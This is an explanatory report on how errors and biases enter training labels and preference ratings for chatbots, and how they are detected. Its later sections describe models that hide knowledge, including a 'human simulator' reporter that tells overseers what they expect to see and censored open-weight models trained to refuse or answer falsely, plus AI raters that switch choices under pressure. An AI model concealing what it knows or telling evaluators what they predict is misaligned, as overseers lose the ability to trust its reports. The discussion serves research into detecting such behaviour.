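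A modest number of checked labels can be enough. Choosing how much to trust each of $m$ supervisors involves at most $m - 1$ unknown quantities, regardless of the size of the student, and the expected loss from choosing badly falls in proportion to the number of checked labels. Rare cases are harder to cover, because a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no examples of a type that makes up 1% of the data. These results about students assume squared error and a student whose predictions are linear in its training labels, and Li and Cai tested them only on synthetic data. The argument about adding $h$ requires neither assumption.

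### When noisy labels are enough

Some theorems show that the truth can be recovered from noisy labels alone if the errors have a particular form. This assumption rules out most choices of $h$.

*Bayes Classifier Cannot Be Learned from Noisy Responses with Unknown Noise Rates* (Bakshi and Maity, 2023) considers a dataset with one label per example. It assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, that the true share of each class is known, and that errors are not too frequent (for two classes, the two error rates must sum to less than 1). Even then, the noisy labels determine the best possible classifier only if there are exactly two classes and each accounts for half of the examples.

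The hospital records from the start of this report illustrate why. Suppose 20% of patients are ill but 26% are recorded as ill. This could happen if the records miss 10% of ill patients and wrongly mark 10% of healthy ones as ill, or if they miss 30% and wrongly mark 15%. If $m$ is the share of ill patients missed and $f$ is the share of healthy patients wrongly marked, a patient is more likely ill than healthy when the probability of being *recorded* as ill exceeds $(1 - m + f)/2$. That cut-off is 50% under the first explanation and 42.5% under the second, so a patient with a recorded probability of 45% is probably healthy under the first but probably ill under the second. If half of all patients were ill, the overall recorded rate would be $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-m) + \tfrac{1}{2}f$, which equals the cut-off, so a developer could read the cut-off from the data, but the noisy labels can't establish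 that half of patients are ill.

A further assumption gives a more hopeful result. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, study two classes with unknown shares and unknown error rates. They prove that the true classes can be recovered under two conditions, and that both are necessary:

- the proportion of wrong labels among examples recorded as one class, plus the proportion among those recorded as the other, is less than 1;
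- neither true class is a mixture of the other class and something else, which they call mutual irreducibility.

Roughly, mutual irreducibility means that some kinds of patient are almost certainly ill and others almost certainly healthy. The lowest and highest probabilities of being recorded as ill then give the error rates. If these probabilities are 15% and 70%, the records must wrongly mark 15% of healthy patients as ill and miss 30% of ill ones. But the theorem covers only random noise, so the calculation doesn't hold if error rates differ between groups.

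Another way to expose a shared error is to collect several labels for each example. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) models these labels as repeated draws from probabilities that depend on the example's true class. With $C$ classes, the clean labels can be recovered if and only if each example has at least $2C - 1$ noisy labels, and even then the method can't determine which recovered class has which name. A yes-or-no question needs three labels per example, and a dataset with 1,000 classes needs 1,999. The draws must be independent, so three newspapers that print the same government script count as one label. Because collecting 1,999 annotations per picture would be too expensive, Nguyen and colleagues generate the extra labels from similar examples in the dataset. That may average out scattered mistakes, but it reproduces any error that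 all the similar examples share.

### Evidence from outside the labelling process

A second measure of the target can expose a shared error if its mistakes have different causes. Health records partly exposed the error in the spending label this way. For example, a biopsy is better evidence about a skin lesion than the opinions of ten more dermatologists looking at the same photograph.

For official claims, the closest equivalent is a statement that goes against the source's own interests. German radio announced the discovery of the Katyn graves in April 1943 and blamed the Soviet Union. Germany had a motive to make the accusation, and the Soviet Union had a motive to deny it, whether or not it was true, so each statement was weak evidence on its own. The Soviet admission in 1990 was much stronger evidence because it went against the government's interests.

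Suppose a government admits to 20% of the massacres it committed and, under pressure or by mistake, to 1% of those it did not commit. An admission multiplies the odds that it was responsible by 20. A denial hardly changes those odds, multiplying them by $0.80/0.99$, or about 0.81. Developers can therefore learn more from what rival sources concede than from counting how many sources take each side. Rivals may still share an error if they rely on the same earlier report or if the truth embarrasses both. Comparing a model's answers across languages shows where the sources disagree, but not which is right.

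Institutions sometimes correct their own errors, as when journals retract papers, courts overturn convictions and statistics offices revise figures. A developer can match a dataset's sources against lists of these corrections to find errors that looked like settled facts at the time of labeling. But the corrected errors are far from a random sample of all errors. Lawyers tend to reopen serious convictions with long sentences, so exonerations are poor evidence of how often courts wrongly convict people of shoplifting. A government that controls its courts and archives may never issue a correction. A label that nobody has retracted may therefore be either correct or unchecked.

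### Checking a random sample

To estimate how common an error is, someone has to check labels chosen at random. If a share $p$ of $n$ checked labels turns out to be wrong, the 95% interval for the rate in the whole dataset is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If 12% of a sample of 400 labels are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is 8.8% to 15.2%. The interval is almost the same whether the dataset has a hundred thousand examples or ten million. Halving its width requires checking four times as many labels.

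An overall error rate can still hide label bias. A group that makes up 5% of the data would supply about 20 of the 400 checked labels, and a 12% error rate in that group would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Anyone who suspects bias in the labels for a particular group, topic or source should draw a separate sample from it and record whether each label is wrong and in which direction.

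The formula also assumes that the checkers are right. In an example from eBay's *A Surprising Pitfall of Human Judgement and How to Correct It*, human judges estimated a rate at 64.1%, plus or minus 3.0 points, when the true rate was 70%. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the judges' mistakes. Suppose that 12% of labels are wrong and the checkers misjudge 5% of both the correct and the incorrect labels. On average, they will report an error rate of $0.12 \times 0.95 + 0.88 \times 0.05$, or 15.8%. If a separate test has established how often the checkers err, the true rate can be recovered as $(0.158 - 0.05)/0.90$, or 12%.

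That correction fails if the checkers learned the same falsehood as everyone else, because the test of their accuracy would probably contain it too. A checker who verifies a Soviet encyclopaedia against other Soviet encyclopaedias will miss any error they share. Cheap checking carries a similar risk. Lab Manager, a trade magazine, reported on a study in which the average rating of 10 to 15 ordinary readers matched professional fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers matched one another, at around \$0.90 a story. The readers saw only headlines and opening sentences and did no research. They could recognise an implausible story but had no way to discover that a plausible, widely repeated one was false.

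### Overruling a mistaken majority

Some questions have no outside test available, but a few of the people asked may know the answer. For these cases, *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each person to answer the question and to predict how others will answer. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

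One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous. The minority who know the capital is Harrisburg expect most people to get it wrong, so nearly everyone predicts a high "yes" vote. The actual "yes" vote falls short of the prediction, which makes "no" surprisingly popular.

Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, illustrate the method with Reno, Nevada, which is west of Los Angeles, though most people assume it is east. Suppose 30% of people know this and expect 15% of others to agree with them, while the other 70% expect only 10% to say "west". The average prediction is $0.3 \times 15 + 0.7 \times 10$, or 11.5%. The method picks "west" because 30% actually give that answer, more than predicted.

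Prelec and colleagues explain why this should work by imagining two possible worlds. In the actual world, 60% of people say yes to the Philadelphia question, while 90% would in a world where Philadelphia was the capital. People who are unsure which world they live in predict something between 60% and 90%, so the actual "yes" vote is below the average prediction. The team proves that when a question has two possible answers and respondents are ideally rational, they always underestimate the vote for the correct answer unless everyone gives it. They also prove that no method based only on votes and stated confidence can do as well, because two questions with opposite answers can produce identical votes and confidence levels.

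The surprisingly popular method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. In the art questions, shared knowledge can mislead a crowd because everyone knows that expensive paintings are rare, and a majority vote counts that fact once for each voter. The average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a \$100,000 work was worth more than \$30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for "expensive" from 50% to about 25%.

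Forecasting has been a harder test. Rutchick and colleagues compared the two methods on American football, elections and basketball.

| Forecasters | Subject | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Football | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Students who did best on a football quiz | Football | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| Online workers | Elections | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Workers who called themselves experts | Elections | 77.3% | 71.8% |
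| Workers who did best on a politics quiz | Elections | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Mostly basketball and betting enthusiasts | Basketball | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The differences are small. Among the tested football experts, the advantage is two or three games out of 216. The pattern is still plausible, because the method depends on a minority that knows more than the others and knows what the others think. People who only believed they were experts made the method's results worse.

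The method has other limits. With more than two possible answers, several may be more popular than predicted, and choosing between them requires further assumptions. Someone who wants a particular answer to win can deliberately predict too few votes for it, although Prelec and colleagues describe a payment scheme that rewards honesty. The method also usually can't correct an existing dataset, because annotators rarely record how they expect others to answer.

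A confident minority can also be wrong. If 10% of respondents believe that the Moon landings were faked, and respondents predict 6% on average, then "faked" is surprisingly popular. The proof excludes such cases by assuming that people understand how the evidence arises in each possible world, which believers in a conspiracy theory do not. In *Hive Mind*, Prelec told Scientific American that minorities can be badly mistaken, but that experts usually know what non-experts will think.

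When censorship works, official claims create the opposite difficulty, because there may be no informed minority to find. Readers in 1970 who had seen only Soviet reference works would have blamed German troops for the Katyn massacre and expected everyone else to do the same. Those who knew that the Soviet secret police were responsible might have thought it unsafe to answer honestly.

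## How do errors enter the ratings that train chatbots, and how are they found?

The questions about Philadelphia and Katyn have right answers, even if few of the people asked know them. Much of a chatbot's training, however, depends on judging which of two responses is better, a question that may have no right answer. A false claim or a shared habit of judgment can enter at each step from the developer's policy to the finished chatbot.

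### From a written policy to a rater's instructions

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment, and a rater has to choose between two responses. Response A explains at length that it does. Response B says in two sentences that economists disagree, especially about large increases.

Before rating begins, the developer writes a policy on how its chatbot should behave. If the policy asks for even-handedness on contested questions, someone at the company has to decide which questions are contested. In some countries, laws on what a model may say limit that decision. If the policy treats the minimum wage as contested, raters should choose the even-handed response, but if it treats the effect on jobs as settled, they should choose whichever response gives the settled answer. Raters who follow the policy carefully will agree with one another in either case,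 so their agreement is no evidence that the policy is right.

The policy then has to be turned into instructions that raters can apply. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI instructed contractors to rate written reviews of computer code. The contractors scored each review from 1 to 7 on whether it covered every severe problem, whether it caught a particular known bug, and whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints. They also gave an overall score, and OpenAI told them to favour reviews that were accurate, comprehensive, concise and free of nitpicking. These aims conflict, because longer reviews catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones. The team did not know which balance would help raters most, so the balance the contractors chose became part of what the model learned.

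A shorter instruction leaves even more to the rater's judgment. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) followed the procedure for HH, a public Anthropic dataset, and told their reviewers to "Choose the most helpful and honest response". A rater following that instruction could pick either of the minimum-wage responses: A because it gives a usable answer, or B because it admits uncertainty.

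Instructions usually include examples, and workers imitate them. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets of questions that crowd workers had written to test language models. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one word pattern, and so did about 61% of the questions in the finished dataset. In a dataset about the duration of events, every example used "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions, although "for how much time" would have meant the same. When the team collected questions for two of the datasets without showing workers examples, the pattern was much rarer.

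Those workers were writing questions, so the study applies to rating only by analogy. But if rating instructions illustrate "a good answer on economic policy" with five answers that all reach the same conclusion, raters could easily pick up the conclusion along with the format.

### The choice between two responses

A rating that compares two responses can record only a difference between them. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, call the features that vary within pairs a dataset's "measurable preferences". If both responses about the minimum wage repeat the same false statistic, the reward model can't learn from the rater's choice that the statistic is false. The way developers generate the pairs therefore limits what raters can correct. In the PRISM dataset, whose responses come from 21 models, the pairs differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model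 answers at all. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four deliberately varied responses to each prompt, and the pairs differ more in content and values.

When the responses do differ, a rater may choose one for a poor reason. Raters are known to favour longer responses and ones that agree with the user. In an example that Min and colleagues found in HH, someone asks whom to call when locked out of a car. The rater chose a long response about an app for getting a jump-start over a short one that suggested the manufacturer's roadside assistance number.

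A rater may also have no preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research on people who answer questions they have no opinion about, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind, and different wording would produce a different preference. Asking again later, rephrasing the question or swapping the order of the responses can expose such ratings. These checks miss differences in how raters interpret the instructions, because someone who takes "helpful" to mean informative and someone who takes it to mean emotionally supportive can both be consistent.

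Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent raters in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a collection of judgments about harm. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent ratings leaned in one direction, so averaging had not cancelled them out. The reversals don't prove that 18.6% of the original verdicts were wrong, because close votes can flip whenever a panel loses members and consistent raters can also be wrong.

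Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly raters hold to their choices. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot responses and explained each choice on a separate page. For four pairs per person, that page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants did not report 91% of these swaps. One had chosen a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but when shown the other response, which calls Lucifer a planet, praised it as "specific and accurate". Some participants may have noticed a swap and said nothing, and none could see the two responses side by side while explaining their choice. Even so, a developer who asks raters to justify their choices can't treat a fluent justification as proof that the rater chose carefully.

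Other errors enter after the rating is finished. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the scores changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only when they inspected the data by hand, months after its release.

### What the reward model learns from a rating

Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. For a prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers response $A$ to response $B$ is

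$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, A) - r(x, B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. The loss on each rating is $-\log P$ of the choice that the rater made. If A scores 1 and B scores 2, the model expects raters to choose B 73% of the time. A rating in favour of B then adds 0.31 to the loss and a rating in favour of A adds 1.31, so a mistaken label pulls on the scores harder than a correct one.

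As with the hospital records, random slips shrink a difference without changing its direction. If 90% of careful raters would choose answer B over answer A, B's score ends up 2.2 points above A's. If one click in ten is a slip, B's recorded share falls to 82% and its lead to 1.5 points. A habit that raters share can reverse the order. Suppose B should lead by 0.5 points, but raters' preference for longer answers adds 1 point to A's score. A then wins 62% of the comparisons.

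Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working conditions could produce this kind of shift. Companies may have the same workers rate responses and review disturbing material, and prolonged strain might change which responses they favour. If 60% of rested raters but only 30% of strained raters would choose response A over response B, a dataset with equal numbers of each group will show 45% choosing A, and the reward model will rank B first. The effect of strain is still a hypothesis, and the paper includes a plan for testing it.

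The usual check on a reward model is how often it predicts raters' choices, but Wu's experiments suggest that this check misses many labeling errors. When 10% of the HH training labels were reversed at random, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses was more sensitive, but it halved only when 16% of the labels were reversed for a small model and 33% for a larger one. The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the closest scores, where raters probably make the most mistakes, nearly destroyed what the model had learned, while reversing the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact.

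The last step can magnify these errors, because training pushes the chatbot towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Wu imitated this by having a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and keeping the highest-scoring response to each. When half the training labels had been reversed, which leaves no information about preferences, a reward model trained on the original labels rated the winning responses no better than randomly chosen ones. Yet the scores from the model trained on the partly reversed labels kept rising as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress. Those scores also became more closely correlated with response length, with the correlation rising from 0.16 to 0.39.

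A reward model that has learned to favour long, confident answers will train the chatbot to take a side on the minimum-wage question and on other contested questions, including ones no rater saw.

### Truthfulness data and political lean

One way to avoid subjective ratings is to reward a model for telling true statements from false ones. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues tried this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), using four datasets: TruthfulQA, whose questions invite false answers; FEVER, based on facts from Wikipedia; SciQ, a set of science questions; and 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods written by language models. They trained reward models of three sizes on each dataset, then had the 12 models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each pairing a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic.

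In 11 of the 12 cases, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left. Three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data also leaned left.

Fulay and colleagues searched the truthfulness datasets for political material and found it in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the others, including 35 SciQ examples about climate change. They removed this material before training the 12 sets of models, so it cannot account for the models' political lean.

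Writing style was another possible explanation for the models' political lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both use "not" more often, a reward model might learn to give lower scores to statements containing the word. To test this, the team trained a very simple model that uses only three-word sequences. On the machine-written facts, it leaned the same way as the full models, so style may explain that result. On the other three datasets, its lean had no clear relation to theirs.

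Three further explanations remain open:

- The left-leaning statements may contain fewer factual errors, at least on topics such as climate change.
- The base models may have learned in pretraining to associate factual prose with left-leaning positions, and the fine-tuning may have brought this out.
- GPT-3.5, which wrote the political statements, may have given the left-leaning ones a more factual tone.

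The results by topic count somewhat against the idea that the models simply reward accuracy. The lean was strong on labour unions and reversed on the death penalty and taxes, where much of the disagreement is about values. Fact-checking the pairs and rewriting both sides in the same style would help show which explanation is right. Under either explanation, a reward model trained on SciQ could lean even if every label were correct, and an audit of the labels would then find nothing to fix.

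### Language models as raters

AI raters are cheaper than people, and some preference datasets, including UltraFeedback, use them for all their ratings. But AI raters make consistent errors of their own. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small open models label tweets and compared their labels with human labels.

| Model | Tweets on abortion labelled as opposed to it | Tweets labelled as hate speech |
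|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 67.5% | 43.0% |
| Zephyr | 27.9% | 43.0% |
| Mistral | 43.9% | 75.2% |
| Qwen | 43.9% | 70.6% |

All three models understated opposition to abortion and overused the neutral label. Adding a reminder about safety and fairness to the prompt made this worse for two of them, and none of the prompts fixed it. On hate speech, Mistral and Qwen labelled more than half of the harmless tweets as hateful.

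Zephyr labeled the correct share of tweets as hate speech, 43%, only because its errors cancelled out. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others, so the share it flagged was $0.43 \times 0.684 + 0.57 \times 0.239 = 0.43$. A developer who compared only the totals would have trusted the model.

These models are far weaker than current ones, and the human labels may contain errors too. Even so, models given the same instructions can err in opposite directions, so changing the AI rater can change the bias of a dataset. Pressure can also make AI raters change their choices. When Wu explicitly pressed 13 models to do so, the median model switched 91% of the time.

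### What the published error rates measure

Published error rates for preference data range from about 1% to nearly 50%. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran cleanlab, the confident-learning software, on five datasets. It flagged 1.4% of ratings in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in HH and 47.8% in SHP, which is built from Reddit users' preferences.

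These shares are error rates only if the model that produced the flags is correct. A model that could not predict people's tastes would disagree with about half of their choices, even if everyone had answered sincerely. Tastes are hard to predict. Movva and colleagues trained reward models on seven preference datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, and the models averaged 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

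HH shows how much the estimate depends on the method.

| Who or what checked the HH labels | Share of labels contradicted |
|---|---|
| Reviewers who could also call a tie, first random sample (Min and colleagues) | 13% |
| The same procedure, second random sample (Min and colleagues) | 33% |
| Anthropic's researchers (cited by Wu) | 37% |
| Confident learning (Pan and colleagues) | 39% |
| Crowd workers (Wu) | 44% |

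The two samples in the first rows had 100 pairs each and came from slightly different versions of the training data. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 20-point gap between them, so the pairs were probably selected differently or the reviewers used different standards.

Two people can disagree about which response is better without either being wrong. Anthropic's researchers and raters agreed on 63% of pairs of responses. This rate would result if both picked the better response 75.5% of the time and erred independently ($0.755^2 + 0.245^2 = 0.63$), in which case about a quarter of the labels would be wrong. It would also result if 74% of the pairs were toss-ups, on which two people agree half the time by chance, and nobody erred on the rest ($0.26 + 0.37 = 0.63$). In that case, none of the labels would be wrong.

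Other evidence can help distinguish toss-ups from rating errors. A pair of responses is more likely to be a toss-up if raters reverse their choice a week later, or choose "tie" when allowed to. If only one response makes a false statement, a reviewer can look the statement up, and the pair has something close to a right answer.

### Searching for a bias that someone has named

Researchers can search preference data for a particular bias using influence functions, which estimate how much each training example adds to a model's mistakes. Min and colleagues took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH. To look for a preference for length, they assembled 2,629 test pairs in which the more helpful response was shorter. To look for sycophancy, a preference for flattery and agreement, they assembled 171 pairs in which the better response was helpful and objective. They then trained a reward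 model and picked out the ratings that raised its loss the most on each test set.

Four reviewers, two of whom co-wrote the study, read the 100 most suspect pairs from each search and 100 random pairs, without seeing the original labels.

| Bias | Mislabelled among the 100 most suspect | Mislabelled among 100 random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 47 | 13 |
| Sycophancy | 55 | 33 |

A reviewer checking the suspect pairs would therefore find wrong labels 3.6 times as fast for length and 1.7 times as fast for sycophancy. More than a third of the suspect labels were correct and others were ties, so reversing them all automatically would have introduced many new errors.

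The search depends on the test pairs. The method scored 0.80 at finding planted length errors, where 0.5 is chance. When the team used test pairs in which the *longer* response was better, the score dropped to 0.20, so the method mostly ranked good labels as more suspect than bad ones. Reversing the most suspect 9.8% of ratings raised the reward model's accuracy from 50% to 64% on pairs where the shorter response was better, but lowered it from 45% to 38% on pairs where the longer one was.

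As few as 50 test pairs were enough, so the search needs few examples once a developer knows what to look for. A developer could look for political lean in the same way, using pairs where the even-handed response is the better one. But on a contested claim, whoever chose the pairs would already have decided which answer was correct.

### Searching without naming the bias

Movva and colleagues designed their method, WIMHF, to discover what raters reward without a list of suspected biases. It has four steps:

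1. Convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's numbers from the other's.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses each difference using a few features (about four per pair, out of 32).
3. Have a language model read five pairs in which a feature is strong and describe it in words, such as "refuses the user's request".
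4. Estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, holding length constant.

On LMArena, a site where the public votes between chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, more than any other feature. In many cases, voters preferred a toxic answer to a proper refusal. Raters for the HH dataset had the opposite preference and marked down responses that went along with violent or illegal requests. Developers who combine the two datasets, as many do, train on contradictory ratings.

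The team then reversed the 1,000 LMArena ratings in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the edited ratings. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing, and its performance on other subjects did not decline.

WIMHF finds patterns in ratings without being told what to look for, but people have to decide whether a pattern is a fault. In Community Alignment, responses that stressed environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Judging from the pairs of responses, the reason seems to be that sustainability had nothing to do with what the users had asked. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters described themselves as being in the political centre or on the left. Reversing those ratings would have rewarded irrelevant answers. The features WIMHF found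 also captured only about two-thirds of what an ordinary reward model could predict, so some of the raters' habits remain unexplained.

Critic models look for faults in individual responses. Nobody has to specify a bias in advance, but the models learn from examples what counts as a fault. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to hide bugs in computer code and trained a version of GPT-4 to write critiques that pointed them out. They then ran it on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the response alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor found that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who saw "flawless" responses without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

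The critic clearly helped people find errors, but by less than the two percentages suggest. The 24% comes only from responses the critic had singled out, and a persuasive critique may have convinced some contractors of a fault that wasn't there. The team found that critics invent bugs more often than people do, and warned that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own.

In *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), people check mainly the labels that look doubtful. A language model labels every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels. People then relabel pairs on which the reward model contradicts the label or barely supports it, and the process repeats. On HH and a dataset of summaries, this matched full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human work. Like confident learning, the method can miss an error that runs through all the labels, because people check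 fewer than one in a thousand of the pairs that look easy.

### Removing or reversing suspect ratings

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 automatic cleaning methods on four datasets. None requires the user to specify a bias to look for. Some treat a rating as suspect if it differs from a language model's or reward model's judgment, and others check for signs of poor quality, such as an overly simple prompt. Yeh and Li trained chatbots on each cleaned dataset and used a separate reward model to score their responses.

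The most reliable method was to remove every pair on which a majority of six public reward models disagreed with the rater. The table gives the average scores of the resulting chatbots.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

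Reversing the labels did worse than removing the pairs in every dataset, and worse than leaving the data unchanged in three of the four. Yeh and Li read 50 of the suspect pairs in HelpSteer2 and found that many had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them. Neither response to such a prompt is worth rewarding, so changing the winner doesn't help. Reversal worked for Movva and colleagues because they had chosen pairs with one clearly unsafe response, so they knew which response should have won.

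Voting also did better than using GPT-4o as the only judge. However, Kohli found that nine AI raters supplied far fewer than nine independent opinions, and the same may be true of the six reward models. Nobody has correct labels for these datasets, so Yeh and Li could not measure how many errors each method caught or how many good ratings it discarded. Instead, they had other AI models score the chatbots trained on the cleaned data. If the scoring models share a bias with the models that cleaned the data, deleting ratings that conflict with that bias will look like an improvement.

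## Does a model trained on false answers still represent the true ones?

A model that repeats a false claim may still contain evidence against it. For example, its pretraining text might have included both the Soviet account of Katyn and accounts that contradicted it, even if later training rewarded only the Soviet one. If the correct answer is still recoverable, an auditor can use the model to find the labels that trained it to give a false one. This would help most with errors that every source in a dataset shares.

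Researchers look for true answers in a model trained on false ones by changing the conditions under which it responds or by reading its activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes a text. Either method may recover only the model's prediction of what somebody else would say.

### Reporting the truth or predicting the labeller

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief could tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after the theft. A model that correctly predicts the faked picture must contain, in some form, the information that someone tampered with the camera. The problem is how to train another part of the model, the reporter, to use that information when someone asks whether the diamond is still there.

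Developers can train the reporter only on cases that people can judge, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. A "direct translator" turns the model's own information into an answer, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. Whenever the person is right, both give the same answer and so have the same loss. They differ only when the video would fool the person, which is when the developer most needs the reporter.

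Labelling mistakes give the simulator a better training score than the translator. Suppose people label 1,000 videos and get 30 wrong because one camera angle hides the diamond's stand. The simulator can match all 1,000 labels, while the translator's answers will differ from the 30 wrong ones. Similarly, a model that has learned to predict a ministry's statements will fit the ministry's labels better than a model that reports what happened.

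In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove formal versions of both points. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that a model can learn, any model that earns the best possible score in every situation simulates the evaluator. Label bias follows such a pattern, unlike random label error.

Their other theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. A training method that evaluates a model only by its behaviour may still produce the simulator. The theorem does not establish how likely this is, and it does not rule out methods that examine the model's internals or favour the honest reporter on some other basis.

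Christiano and colleagues suggest training several reporters in different ways and investigating whenever even one reports tampering. They reason that a reporter imitating people would raise an alarm only if people would. A label auditor could likewise review every label that at least one detector disputes. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead proposes varying oversight quality during training and telling the model how good the oversight is, in the hope that the model will later answer as if an ideal evaluator were checking. For a disputed official claim, though, someone would first have to decide which evaluators were better.

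### Censored Chinese models

Most experiments on hidden knowledge use models that researchers have trained to lie. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) instead uses Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The developers trained these models to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often refuse questions about these subjects or answer them falsely, but occasionally they answer correctly.

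The team had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 censored topics. Qwen3-32B, one of the censored models, answered each question five times. The team selected 100 questions with low accuracy, using ten to tune its methods and 90 for the test. It favored questions that the model answered sometimes truthfully and sometimes falsely over questions that it always refused, so the test covers subjects about which the model probably contains true information.

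To get reference facts, the team had GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model without this censorship, answer every question 20 times. They kept a fact if it appeared in at least three of the 20 answers and Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged it correct, which produced more than 1,500 facts. Gemini 3 Flash also graded the censored models' answers against these facts. Any error that GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 3 Flash shared would therefore count as a fact.

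The elicitation methods included changing the context of a question, altering the activations, and briefly training the model further on other subjects. Most increased the number of correct facts, but none removed every false answer. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a smaller model, ten answers to each question yielded 26% of the facts before further training on honesty in unrelated matters and 73% afterward. None of the added material concerned the censored topics, so the model must already have contained those facts. Ordinary chat material sometimes helped too, which suggests that some methods work by disrupting the model's tendency to withhold information.

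The most useful result for auditing labels is that the censored models could classify their own false answers as false. When the team presented an answer as another model's work, the censored models judged it almost as accurately as GPT-4.1-mini. Asking a model directly whether its last answer was inaccurate was less reliable. Qwen3-32B more often flagged truthful answers as inaccurate when asked this way, and the smaller model reported inaccuracy more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

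The team also tried probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. It trained them on 306 pairs, each with the same statement once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. The probes did nearly as well as self-classification for the smaller model and worse for Qwen3-32B, but they need less computation because the model does not have to write out a judgment. However, the team chose the wording of the instructions and the layer to read by comparing results on data with known answers, which an auditor with no checked labels could not do.

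The test probably makes detection look easier than it would be in an ordinary dataset. The team left out answers that mixed truth and falsehood so much that its measures disagreed. The test also contained many false answers, whereas most labels in a typical dataset are correct. Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 labels, of which 400 are false, with a detector that catches 80% of the false labels and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones. It will flag 320 false labels and 480 correct ones, so most of its flags will be wrong.

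### Searching the activations without labels

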